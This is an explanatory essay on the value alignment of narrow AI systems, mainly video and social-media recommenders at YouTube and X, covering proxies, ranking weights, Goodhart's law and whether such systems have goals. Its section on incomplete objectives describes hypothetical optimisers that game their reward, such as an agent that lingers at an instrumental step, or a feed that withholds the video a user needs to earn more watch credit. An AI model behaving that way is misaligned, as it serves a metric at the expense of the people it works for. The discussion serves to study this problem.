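# Value alignment of narrow AI systems, and whether it requires human-centred design

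## What narrow systems, human-centred design and value alignment are

A narrow AI system is one that people build and deploy for a single task or a small family of tasks, such as ranking posts, scoring patients or allocating school places. Value alignment means making AI systems behave in keeping with human values. Narrow systems already determine a good part of what people watch and read, although much of the writing on alignment is about more advanced systems. A video feed that engineers set up to raise watch time illustrates the difficulties of aligning a narrow system.

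Until 2012 YouTube designed its search results and suggested videos to drive views. It told video makers that this rewarded videos that attracted clicks, even from people who left soon afterwards. The company then switched to suggesting videos that increase the time a viewer spends watching, counting both the next video and the ones after it. It said that more watching was a sign of happier viewers and also opened up more revenue for the site's partners. According to a later account from YouTube, views immediately fell by 20%, but the company kept the change. The employee who wrote it, who had spent over a decade building the recommender, conceded that watch time is also flawed, because people sometimes stay up late watching random videos and regret it.

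The case raises two questions. Can a system built to optimise a number serve human values, or do its designers have to start from the people it affects? And does it make sense to speak of such a system's own goals or values? YouTube tells video makers on a current help page that "the algorithm has two goals", which are to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to maximise long-term viewer satisfaction. That may be shorthand for what the company wants, or it may be a literal claim about software, which would need much more defence.

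### The working parts of a feed

A recommender system selects and orders items for each person, often without a search query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes such systems in social media, news, music, shopping and advertising. A system's *purpose* is what people want it for, stated in human terms. YouTube's purpose is roughly to help people find videos that they want to watch and will get some value from. Software cannot maximise a purpose stated in words, so engineers give it an *objective*, a mathematical quantity that they train or program it to maximise or minimise. In 2012, YouTube made watch time the objective of its feed.

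A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the purpose. Liu, Han and colleagues at ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, note in *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) that video platforms widely use watch time as a proxy for satisfaction, and that a video's length and popularity can distort it. The same quantity is often both proxy and objective, but a hospital, for example, can track readmissions as a proxy for good care without training any software to reduce them.

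*Engagement* is recorded user behaviour, such as clicks, replies, shares and watch time, and it may not fully reflect what users value. *Beyond a Scalar* (2026) describes watch time as the primary engagement feedback on short-video platforms, because platforms can log it for nearly every video they show, while few viewers leave a comment. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) names TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels among the feeds that depend on predicting watch time.

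The *ranker* is the part of a recommender that scores items and puts them in order. The social network X has published much of the code for its own, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced a post's path through the 2025 version. When someone opens the For You timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, removes those that are too old or that the person has already seen, scores the rest, filters again and mixes in advertisements. To produce the score, a model predicts 15 probabilities for each post, such as the chance that this viewer will like it, reply to it or repost it. The base score is a weighted sum:

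score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Each p is a predicted probability and each w is a weight that X sets. The base score is then multiplied by further factors. With the default values in the code, a reply from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its base score.

Most of the human choice in this arrangement is in setting the weights. In the release that Bekavac and Mayer audited, every weight had a default of zero and X had left out the real values, so an outsider could see which kinds of engagement the system predicts but not which it rewards. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), X released an updated prediction model in January 2026 that still adds up weighted predictions, and the weights it published that August cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. Without any retraining, this change reduced what a post gains from a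 2% predicted chance of drawing a reply from 0.27 points to 0.10.

The *operator* is the company or public body that runs the system and sets its objective. For example, X is the operator of its timeline, and a city's education department is the operator of software that allocates school places. *Affected parties* are everyone the system affects, whether or not they use it. A person named in a false viral post is an affected party even if they have no account. Stray and colleagues list users, content producers, platforms and non-users as groups that a recommender has to serve at once.

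### Supervised learning and reinforcement learning

Engineers have two main ways of fitting such a system to its objective. In supervised learning, they give a model many examples labelled with the correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its predictions come close to those answers. In reinforcement learning, the learner takes actions, receives a numerical reward rather than correct answers, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more reward over time. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) add in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that such learners usually also have an estimate of how valuable different situations are in the long run and a model of how the environment responds. A supervised ranker predicts what a viewer will do with one item, while a reinforcement learner can also give that item credit for what the viewer does later.

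YouTube has used both. *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) describes a supervised ranker. It was trained on records of videos the site had shown to people, including whether each person clicked and, if so, how long they watched. The technique, weighted logistic regression, weights each click by the time watched and counts each non-click once. Suppose the site shows a video 100 times, five people click, and between them they watch for 20 minutes. The model then learns odds of 20 to 95, or 0.21, which is close to the true average of 0.20 minutes per showing. The approximation holds as long as clicks are rare. The feed ranks videos by this forecast of watch time, highest first.

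*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats a 2019 YouTube recommender as the cleanest public case of reinforcement learning in a working product. The learner chose one video from a catalogue of about a million, based on a summary of the user's watch history. Its policy assigned a probability to every video in the catalogue. This learned policy was one part of a larger recommender system.

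The benefit of optimising for longer-term reward seems real but is hard to measure. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) compared supervised models with a learner that maximised reward over a whole session, giving later rewards less weight. The session-level learner scored higher on every estimate of long-term utility but did modestly worse on standard retrieval tests. Those estimates relied on logged behaviour and a model of user feedback, which are weaker evidence than a trial with live users.

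### Designing for people and designing for a metric

The standard ISO 9241-210, part of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), defines human-centred design as an approach that aims to make interactive systems more usable by focusing on how people use them and by applying findings from ergonomics and usability research. Designers who follow it work from an explicit understanding of users, their tasks and their surroundings. They involve users throughout, and they repeatedly evaluate the design from the users' point of view and revise it. ISO prefers "human-centred" to "user-centred" because the standard also addresses effects on people who are not users, though it acknowledges that the two terms are often synonyms in practice. ISO confirmed the standard as current in 2025.

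Value sensitive design is a method for bringing stakeholders' values into technical design, developed by Batya Friedman and her collaborators since the early 1990s. It considers both the people who use a technology (direct stakeholders) and those who are affected by it without using it (indirect stakeholders). Stray and colleagues place their own work in this tradition. They take values to be what people "consider important in life" and combine conceptual, empirical and technical work to build those values into a design. The methods of value sensitive design include stakeholder analysis and citizen consultation. Drawing on this line of thought, Gabriel and Ghazavi advise technologists to ask early on whether to develop a given technology at all.

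A team that designs for a metric picks a quantity it can measure, builds a system to raise it, and keeps the changes that do so. People are involved mainly as a source of data. A human-centred team would ask whether the people concerned could do what they came to do, and a value sensitive team would also ask who else is affected.

The contrast is one of degree, since somebody chose every metric for a reason. YouTube's own account of its metrics reads like a series of attempts to get closer to what viewers want. Clicks were a poor measure because a tennis fan looking for match footage could keep clicking on videos of people talking about the match in their bedrooms. Watch time was meant to fix that. But viewers also turned out to regret some of their watching, so the company began asking them to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime".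 Because few people answer surveys, YouTube trained a model to predict everyone else's answers, and it checks the predictions against real answers held back from training. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". The same report described two newer metrics, total time on the site and "quality watch time".

This is YouTube's own account of its motives, and revenue was among them from the beginning. Asking viewers what they thought of a video is still human-centred, but YouTube then turned the answers into another number for the system to raise. A team that starts from people also ends up with a number to optimise if its product is a ranker, because a ranker needs an objective. Stray and colleagues make this point to critics of engagement, who still have to say what a feed should optimise instead. The two kinds of design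 differ in who had a say in the number, and in whether anyone later goes back to those people to see how it worked out.

### What alignment usually means

Gabriel and Ghazavi trace the usual statement of the alignment problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In 1960, before recommender systems existed, he warned that people who hand their purposes to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly describes the failure as giving machines "objectives that are imperfectly aligned with our own". Both men picture an agent that pursues a goal across many situations and may reach it in ways its makers did not foresee. Alignment, on this view, is a relation between the agent's goal and ours.

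A narrow system fits the picture awkwardly, partly because it is hard to say which part of it has the goal. In X's ranker, the prediction model learns to forecast likes and replies accurately. Staff at X choose the weights, and a few lines of code add up the results and sort them. The model could forecast perfectly while the feed served its readers badly. The feed as a whole does have an objective, but the operator supplies a large part of it from outside.

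A second difficulty is the number of people involved. Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that technical work on alignment has concentrated on one agent serving one person. A feed serves many people, and they disagree. Stray and colleagues describe alignment as making systems enact the intentions of their designers and users. This definition stops working when designers and users want different things, for example if the company running a video platform wants someone to watch for another hour and that person wants to go to bed.

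Narrow systems such as X's feed also raise a different problem of control. Wiener worried about a machine that people cannot effectively interfere with, but X could lower the weight of a reply whenever it chose. A feed can work against the people it affects while remaining under its operator's control, because the operator may be unable to tell or may have little reason to change it.

The word "alignment" can still be useful for narrow systems. Gabriel and Ghazavi speak of "social value misalignment" when software for health care, credit or criminal justice treats some groups worse than others, and most of their examples are systems that do one job. But the word then has several competing meanings, and a system can be aligned in one sense but not another.

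### Language models inside narrow systems

The line between narrow and general systems is also less sharp than it was, because some feeds now use large language models, which can handle many different text tasks. In the X code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, the company's language model, Grok, can attach 13 labels to each post. Four filters use these labels to remove posts marked as gore, adult content, spam or violence, and some labels also affect the ranking. This layer is switched off by default in the released code, and the setting on the live site is not public. For the older parts of the ranker, an auditor could ask which numbers X had chosen. Auditing the labels would require knowing the criteria Grok applies, but the release does not state them, and the code does not define "spam" or "low quality".

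Other companies are also bringing language models into their recommendation systems, at different speeds. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that the company was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. *PLUM* (2025) describes a system launched by YouTube that adapts a pre-trained language model to retrieve candidate videos; its developers left ranking for later work. LinkedIn tried using a language model to rank its feed, but *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports that it never beat the existing production model in live use. The language model needed hundreds of tokens, the small units in which such models process text, to represent each post. It also struggled with posts from people's own networks, because a text prompt conveys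 poorly how close two people are. LinkedIn's engineers favoured a different ranker, which represents each post in a member's history with two tokens.

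## How a human purpose becomes a metric, and why optimising the metric departs from it

A team makes seven decisions to turn what people want from a feed into an order of posts on a screen. It states the purpose, chooses a target variable to stand for it, records data, picks a loss function for training, sets weights and constraints, decides what the system may do with its scores, and chooses what to monitor once the system is running. Most of these decisions look like routine engineering, but each involves a judgement about what matters and to whom. Rieder, Gordon and Sileno (2023) point out in *Mapping Value(s) in AI* that many design decisions seem innocuous but have consequences that are not obvious at first. They add that because most AI systems exist to differentiate, these decisions often determine who wins and who loses.

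### From the purpose to the data

Writing down a purpose already means putting some values above others. Stray and colleagues give the example of free expression and safety, which can conflict when a social network lets people say anything they like and some of its other users feel threatened. They also describe a platform that can infer that someone has an eating disorder. If research indicates that dieting videos harm such people, the platform's team has to decide whether to withhold videos that this person has asked to see. A team that writes "help people find what they want" has decided not to, possibly without discussing it. A purpose that only states what to avoid does not help much either. Engineers who are told that a news recommender should not promote false stories still have to work out which true ones to pick. Mistakes at this stage are hard to catch because every later test compares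 the system with the purpose as written, or with something narrower.

The *target variable* is the measurable outcome that a model learns to predict. X predicts replies, among other things, and a reply is a reasonable sign that a post has started a conversation, but people also reply when a post makes them angry. A team that counts both as the same event has decided that the difference does not matter or is not worth the expense of measuring. Developers made a similar decision when they built software that used patients' past health-care costs as a measure of their medical needs. High accuracy can hide the mistake, because a model can score just as well in testing by predicting angry replies as by predicting friendly ones.

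Engineers also have reason to prefer targets that they can observe quickly. Stray and colleagues note that subscription services need to keep their subscribers, but that long-term outcomes are difficult for current recommender designs to handle. A service can check its logs the next morning to see whether someone finished an episode, but it takes a year to find out whether a year's subscription was worthwhile, and by then the outcome reflects thousands of recommendations.

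The logs have no entry for a reader who learned something from a post, closed the app and rang a friend. They also depend on what the system showed earlier, because nobody can reply to a post they never saw. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes a loop in which people's behaviour becomes training data, the trained algorithm determines what they see next, and what they see affects their behaviour. One of the paper's examples is MusicLab, an experiment in which participants evaluated songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs dominated, but a song's popularity varied widely between identical settings. Its quality, which the researchers measured in a control condition, predicted its popularity poorly. An engineer with only one setting's download log could easily have concluded that listeners preferred the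 top songs, when those songs had partly benefited from early luck.

The choice of data may matter more than the choice of algorithm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave much more alike than two copies of the same algorithm trained on different data.

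### From the data to a score

A *loss function* is a formula that scores how bad each wrong prediction is, and training makes the total as small as possible. In choosing the formula, the team decides which errors count, for which users, and how much. YouTube made such a choice in its 2016 ranker when it weighted clicks by watch time. A simpler approach is to add up the errors over everything the site has shown, which gives heavy users more influence than light ones.

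Accurate averages can hide errors in individual predictions. Suppose that 90% of users have a 1% chance of replying to a certain kind of post and the other 10% have an 11% chance. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart does best by predicting 2% for everyone. This matches the average reply rate but is wrong for every user, and a dashboard that compared average predictions with average outcomes would show perfect agreement.

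The predictions then need combining. A more compact way to write the weighted sum of predicted probabilities in X's ranker, with a standing for an action such as a like or a reply, is:

score = Σₐ wₐ × P(a)

Suppose post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, while post B has a 0.04 chance of each. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of r, A scores 0.10 + 0.01r and B scores 0.04 + 0.04r. With r at 1, A leads by 0.11 to 0.08. With r at 2, they tie at 0.12, and with r at 3, B leads by 0.16 to 0.13. Raising the reply weight past 2 reverses the order, although the posts, the viewer and the predictions stay the same.

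Data on likes and replies cannot settle what r should be, because r depends on how much a reply is worth compared with a like. An operator can test which value of r keeps people on the site longest, but choosing r that way means deciding that time on the site is what counts. A bad choice is easy to miss because any value of r produces a plausible-looking feed, and users never see the feed that another value would have given them.

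Operators also add constraints and adjustments to the sum. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one person's AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026, describes several. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%, so that one prolific account cannot fill the feed. Replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows keep 75%. One post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place if fewer than 1,000 people have seen it. In setting each of these numbers, the operator decides what is fair between authors. Authors are unlikely to notice, because a post that a multiplier has held back looks to them like a post that people didn't care for.

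### The weights that X has published

Twitter, now X, released much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. According to Narayanan, no major social media platform had published its formula for engagement before. Twitter kept the weights separate from the code and adjusted them frequently, and it had already updated the published file once by the time he wrote.

In that release, a like had a weight of 0.5 and an ordinary reply 13.5. A reply thus counted 27 times as much as a like, far above the ratio of 2 at which the ranking of the two example posts reverses. Post B would have scored 0.56 and post A 0.185. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, according to the software vendor PostEverywhere. helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again* gives a weight of roughly −369 for a report.

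Narayanan liked parts of the formula. Negative feedback, such as choosing "not interested", had a high weight, so people could improve their feeds with a little effort. Twitter also did not appear to predict whether someone would merely pause on a tweet. He thought using such a prediction would amplify trashy content that people cannot help staring at. But he warned against drawing strong conclusions from the numbers. For example, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, and their reach could have grown by less or more than that, because reach also depends on how users respond and how the system then reacts.

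The code X released in January 2026 revealed less about the company's priorities. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the release replaced almost all hand-coded features with a model that learns from patterns of engagement, and X did not publish a matching table of weights. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" and complained that such releases give a pretence of transparency.

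The August release did include the weights. In *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, Kumari cites an estimate that the release was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one. X still held back the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, saying bad actors could use the information to evade them. The table gives weights reported in Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* and the predicted probability at which each action would change a post's score by 0.05.

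| Predicted action | Weight | Probability that moves the score by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% |
| Repost | 1 | 5% |
| Reply, quote or share by direct message | 5 | 1% |
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 0.25% |
| Blocking the author | −31 | 0.16% |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0.12% |
| Muting the author | −59 | 0.08% |
| Reporting the post | −234 | 0.02% |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post. The formula does not count likes or reports that the post has already received, so some readers were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels out 468 likes. Reports are also far rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to affect the ranking at all.

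The weights are harder to interpret as a measure of what X values because they also reflect how rare each action is. A reply has ten times the weight of a like, partly because people reply less often and perhaps also because X considers replies better. The published number does not separate these reasons. Given the predictions, an outsider can work out how the feed will order two posts, but not how much X values conversation.

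The August code also predicts how long a viewer will spend on a post, the kind of passive signal that Narayanan had been pleased not to find. Each second has a weight of 0.004, so if the model's output is in plain seconds, a predicted ten-second pause adds 0.04 to the post's score, the same as an 8% chance of a like.

Published weights go out of date quickly. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September. Mick is an X user who reads the releases with the help of an AI model, so the figures are somewhat uncertain, but small, frequent changes fit what Narayanan described in 2023.

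### From the score to the screen

The effect of a score depends on what the operator lets the system do with it. The system can respond to a low score by moving a post down, putting it behind a warning or removing it, with very different consequences for the post's author. An engineer who studied only the ranker would miss these later steps. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X selects 50 posts for a feed but shows 35, because a separate visibility system removes some after the ranking. That system applies 26 fewer checks if the viewer follows the author. X then adds advertisements, and can reorder ordinary posts so that the advertisements appear only next to suitable ones.

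The people affected by errors at this step cannot see them unless the operator reveals them. If X wrongly labels a post as spam, the person who wrote it sees only that few people read it. In August 2026, X began a pilot that lets some users look up the labels on their own accounts and posts. Kumari reports that the pilot is initially open to a random selection of eligible accounts that are at least a year old.

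The last step is monitoring, where the operator decides which signs of trouble to look for. If the operator watches only the quantity that the system maximises, a system that is going wrong will look like a success. For example, Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reported how Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded in August 2026 to research on posts that provoke anger. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing such posts, and that the company knew angry replies had this effect. A chart of total replies would not have revealed the problem, so someone had to examine what the replies were like.

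X's remedy was to favour replies between friends, which Bier described as a "15x boost". According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is an original one, which makes the weight four times as large. Bier said that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude, but this is the company's own claim, and Engadget's reporter had noticed no such improvement. X also left the ordinary reply weight unchanged, so an angry reply to a stranger still counts as much as a friendly one.

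### Goodhart's law and noisy measures

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later catalogued several variants, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), among other work on AI objectives, cites their catalogue. A measure can go wrong because it is noisy or because it leaves something out, and these flaws cause quite different damage.

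Take noise first. Suppose that every video has a true value V to its viewer, and that the site sees only a proxy P, where:

P = V + N

N is noise, such as a viewer leaving the room while the video plays. Assume that V and N are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Given a proxy score of p, the expected true value is then:

E[V | P = p] = p × var(V) / (var(V) + var(N)) = p/2

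A video with a score of 4 has an expected value of 2, because a very high score usually takes both a good video and good luck. Value and noise have equal variances here, so each contributes half the score on average. If the noise had a variance of 9 instead, the expected value would be a tenth of the score.

Selection widens the gap in absolute terms. The best-scoring of 1,000 such videos will have a proxy score of about 4.6 on average and a true value of about 2.3. A site that could observe true value directly would find a video worth about 3.2. So a site that selects by proxy score gets roughly 70% of the available benefit, while its dashboard shows twice the benefit that viewers received.

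This is a fairly mild problem if the bell curves hold. Higher scores still mean better videos on average, so the site does well to rank by the proxy as long as it does not treat the scores as accurate measures of value. But if the noise occasionally takes enormous values and true value does not, the very highest scores may be almost entirely noise. Watch time could behave like this if some people fall asleep with autoplay on, and the most-watched video might then be the one most likely to be playing with nobody watching.

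### What the metric leaves out

Omissions are more dangerous, because raising a metric can reduce whatever it does not measure. Suppose a feed's true value to a user is x + 2y, where x is entertainment and y is, say, how well informed the user becomes. The site measures only x. Because x and y compete for the same limited attention, the best available combinations lie on the curve x² + y² = 1, where neither x nor y is negative.

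| x (the metric) | y | True value, x + 2y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.89 | 2.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Raising the metric helps at first, because adding a little entertainment reduces information very little. True value to the user peaks at 2.24 (the square root of 5) when x is about 0.45, then falls. It is back to its starting level when x reaches 0.80, and is half that level when the metric is at its maximum.

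An operator who ran experiments during the first part of this climb would correctly find that users were happier as the metric rose. That correlation would later reverse, and the operator could not tell from the metric when it had. This failure differs from that of a noisy proxy, where the best-scoring item is still the best bet, because here the highest score on the metric gives the worst outcome on the curve.

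Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a much more general result. They model a principal, the person on whose behalf a system acts, whose utility depends on several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so the system cannot increase every attribute at once. The principal gives the system an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the system optimises it indefinitely. The theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this to make the principal's utility arbitrarily low, whichever incomplete objective they chose.

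In the feed with entertainment and information, the user's true value never falls below 1.0, because information cannot go below zero, so "arbitrarily low" is too strong for that example. The loss is unlimited only if running down an omitted attribute does unlimited damage. Suppose that true value is log x + log y, with natural logarithms, that x + y = 1, and that the metric is still x. The best split is half and half, which gives a true value of −1.4. Raising x to 0.9 gives −2.4, 0.99 gives −4.6, and 0.999 gives −6.9. The metric barely rises after 0.9, but the true value to the principal keeps falling without limit as x approaches 1. Food and sleep are like this over some range, because no amount of entertainment makes up for having none.

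How far the theorem applies to a narrow system depends mainly on whether the system can optimise its objective indefinitely. A video feed competes for a limited resource, the viewer's time, and its objective omits things the viewer cares about. But it can only choose among existing videos, the viewer can leave, and the operator can change the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the principal can do better if they can update the objective over time, or if the objective can refer to the full state of the world. YouTube's move from clicks to watch time and then to survey answers is a rough version of updating. Updating works only if the operator can tell that the old objective has stopped helping, which requires evidence from outside the metric.

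Including the real goal in the objective may still not be enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines objectives that give a large reward for reaching the real goal and a small one for an instrumental goal, a state useful mainly as a step towards it. In the paper's main example, the agent earns a large reward, M, for reaching the real goal, but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If it stays at the intermediate step instead, it earns an average of M/20 for as long as it remains there. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore never goes on to the real goal.

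If M is 100, staying put earns 5 per step, while reaching the goal earns 100 once. If a thousand steps without reward follow, the average is about 0.1 per step. Some feeds have a similar structure. A person who wants to mend a tap may close the site as soon as they find the right video, so a system that gets a little credit for every minute of searching could collect more by never showing it to them. The paper's result undermines the idea that a small error in the objective can only cause a small loss, but it concerns an ideal optimiser in a simple model and does not establish that any real feed behaves this way.

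### Impulsive and considered choices

So far we have assumed that each item has a single true value to the user, which the metric measures badly. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan question that assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). Platforms infer what users want from their behaviour, an approach economists call *revealed preference*. But people often do things in the moment that they do not want on reflection, such as finishing a packet of crisps or watching one more video.

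Their model gives each user two sets of preferences. System 1 is quick and impulsive, and System 2 is slower and reflects what the person wants overall. An item can appeal strongly to one and hardly at all to the other. Users may keep scrolling on impulse when, on reflection, they would have stopped, and the platform sees only their behaviour. Kleinberg and his co-authors assume for the sake of argument that the platform wants only to make its users better off. It can still fail, because engagement may rise when users value the content more or when they find it harder to put down.

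In an invented example, a person watches one feed for 20 minutes and is glad of all of it. They watch another for 40 minutes, are glad of the first ten and wish they had gone to bed instead of watching the other 30. If a welcome minute is worth 1 to them and an unwelcome minute is worth −0.5, the first feed is worth 20 and the second is worth −5. The second feed is twice as good by watch time, so a platform that compared the two on that metric in an experiment would choose it. More data of the same kind would only make the platform more confident in that choice.

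Under this model, engagement can still sometimes be a good guide. If the available items that hold people's attention are also the ones they value on reflection, a platform can increase both engagement and the value people get. This depends on the content, and may differ between a site of university lectures and one of short comic clips. The considered side can also act, for example by deleting the app, so whether people return over months may provide information that minutes watched tonight do not.

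Lerman makes the stronger claim that training favours people's impulsive reactions. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than deliberate ones and more consistent from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A system that engineers optimise for predictive accuracy will therefore learn them best, without anyone intending it. The argument is plausible, but Lerman offers it as a framework for research and does not test the mechanism. Lerman also cites work by Kleinberg and others on the *inversion problem*, the difficulty of inferring what is in someone's mind from behaviour that reflects it imperfectly. That difficulty would remain even if fast and slow reactions were equally easy to predict.

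It is also debatable whether a person's considered preference should take priority over the impulse behind a click. People sometimes plan evenings of self-improvement that they would not enjoy, and an operator that overrode their clicks for their own good would be taking on a lot of responsibility. The argument against watch time requires only that preference and impulse can differ, and that a log of minutes watched does not show which one produced them.

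### When a narrow metric is harmless

A narrow metric does little harm if it captures the whole purpose, if the system can take few actions, or if what the metric leaves out matters little or does not get worse as the metric rises. A system does not need to meet all of these conditions fully, since a strict limit on what it can do may make up for a rather crude objective.

A chess engine's metric matches its purpose about as closely as any can. Its purpose is to win games, and the rules of chess define winning completely, so a checkmate is exactly what the user meant by a win. Because the engine can only choose legal moves, users need not worry that it won by using up something valuable outside the game. During a game it relies on a proxy, a numerical estimate of how good each position is. The estimate can be wrong, but such an error leads to a lost game, which the user is already checking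 for.

The same chess engine can be badly misaligned when used for a different purpose. A teacher who wants to keep a nine-year-old interested in chess does not want software that beats the child in fifteen moves every afternoon. The engine's objective is still precise and the engine is still just as good at it, but the objective now omits the child's enjoyment, which the engine reduces by winning. Whether a metric is harmless therefore depends on what people are using the system for, so an engineer cannot determine this by inspecting the software.

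The obvious metric for a spam filter is accuracy, the share of messages it sorts correctly, but this fits the filter's purpose imperfectly because it treats all mistakes alike. Most people would rather see several advertisements than miss one letter from a hospital. Suppose that hiding a genuine message is c times as bad as letting a piece of spam through. The filter should then hide a message only if the probability that it is spam exceeds c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 99% if hiding a genuine message is 99 times as bad. Someone has to choose c, and a team that simply maximises accuracy is in effect setting it to 1.

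Even with a poor choice of c, an ordinary email filter does limited damage, because it can only move messages to another folder. The recipient can look there, find the hospital's letter and mark it as genuine, which fixes the mistake and provides a corrected example for the next round of training. Spammers will try to defeat whatever signals the filter uses, but when they succeed, the spam arrives in the inbox, where the user will almost certainly notice it.

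The same classifier becomes riskier if it can do more. If it deleted messages outright, for example, the recipient could not discover its errors. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes some spam checks in X's code that catch as much spam as possible but raise more false alarms, and X applies these checks more strictly to posts from strangers. This is sensible for readers, who did not ask for a stranger's post and lose little if it disappears, but the stranger can lose every reader who does not already follow them because of a false alarm.

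## Whether a narrow system has goals

YouTube's statement that its algorithm has two goals could be true in one sense and false in another, because "the system's goal" can mean at least four things. It can mean what the operator wants from the system, the objective engineers trained it on, the goal that best predicts how the trained system behaves, or a goal the system represents internally.

### Four goals in one feed

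Some feeds rank videos by forecast watch time, as YouTube's did in 2016. The operator of such a feed wants a mixture of satisfied viewers and revenue. The training objective is narrower. As at X, engineers train the model only to forecast accurately, not to increase watch time, and it would score just as well by correctly forecasting that everyone will leave. The push towards more watching comes from the ranking step, which puts the videos with the highest forecasts first.

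The goal that best predicts the feed's behaviour may be different again. Suppose longer videos nearly always had more watch time in the training data, and the model came to rely on length. An observer might then predict the feed best by assuming it tries to show people the longest video on a familiar subject, although nobody at the company chose that goal. An engineer who examined the model's internals might find numbers that track video length and the viewer's history, but nothing that represents a target amount of viewing.

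Reinforcement learning researchers face a similar ambiguity. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) examines the claim that maximising expected total reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. It treats separately the case where the goals are the agent's own desires and the case where they are its designer's.

In principle, company documents and code can show what the operator wants and what the training objective is. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree mainly about whether the trained system has a goal of its own, and what evidence would show that it does. A thermostat, a supervised ranker and a reinforcement-learning recommender are good test cases because the main positions differ on which of them have goals.

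### Goals as a way to predict behaviour

Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is a strategy for predicting what a thing will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. We can also predict things from physics, as forecasters do with the weather, or from their design, as we usually do with computers. According to the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark*, Dennett holds that we adopt the intentional stance because it gives the right predictions, and he sometimes extends it to machines as simple as a thermostat.

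Dennett, in *True Believers*, contrasts two views of belief. For a realist, whether someone has a belief is an objective fact about what is inside them, like whether they have a virus. For an interpretationist, it is more like whether they have style or talent. Dennett combines elements of both views, holding that we attribute beliefs and desires by interpreting behaviour, but that the patterns we pick out are real. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he imagines an observer who does not see people this way and marvels when an ordinary prediction about human behaviour comes true. That observer has missed patterns in human affairs that "impose themselves, not quite inexorably but with great vigor".

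The obvious worry is that this attributes goals to too many systems. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives the example of explaining that a thermostat closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would help. The paper proposes a "unity condition" for deciding when such an explanation is worth having. For example, an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. The goal of getting food explains all of those cases and only those, which no single chemical explanation does.

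A thermostat does badly by this standard because one simple mechanism explains every time it turns on the heating. A supervised ranker does only a little better, since "it forecasts watch time for each video and sorts them" predicts its behaviour at least as well as "it wants people to keep watching". The case is stronger for a reinforcement-learning recommender. The videos it chooses to open sessions may have little in common except that they tend to lead to long sessions, in which case describing its goal connects choices that would otherwise look unrelated. The difference is one of degree, which fits the advice in *Grokking the Intentional Stance* to stop debating whether a system is an agent and ask how much sense it makes to consider it one.

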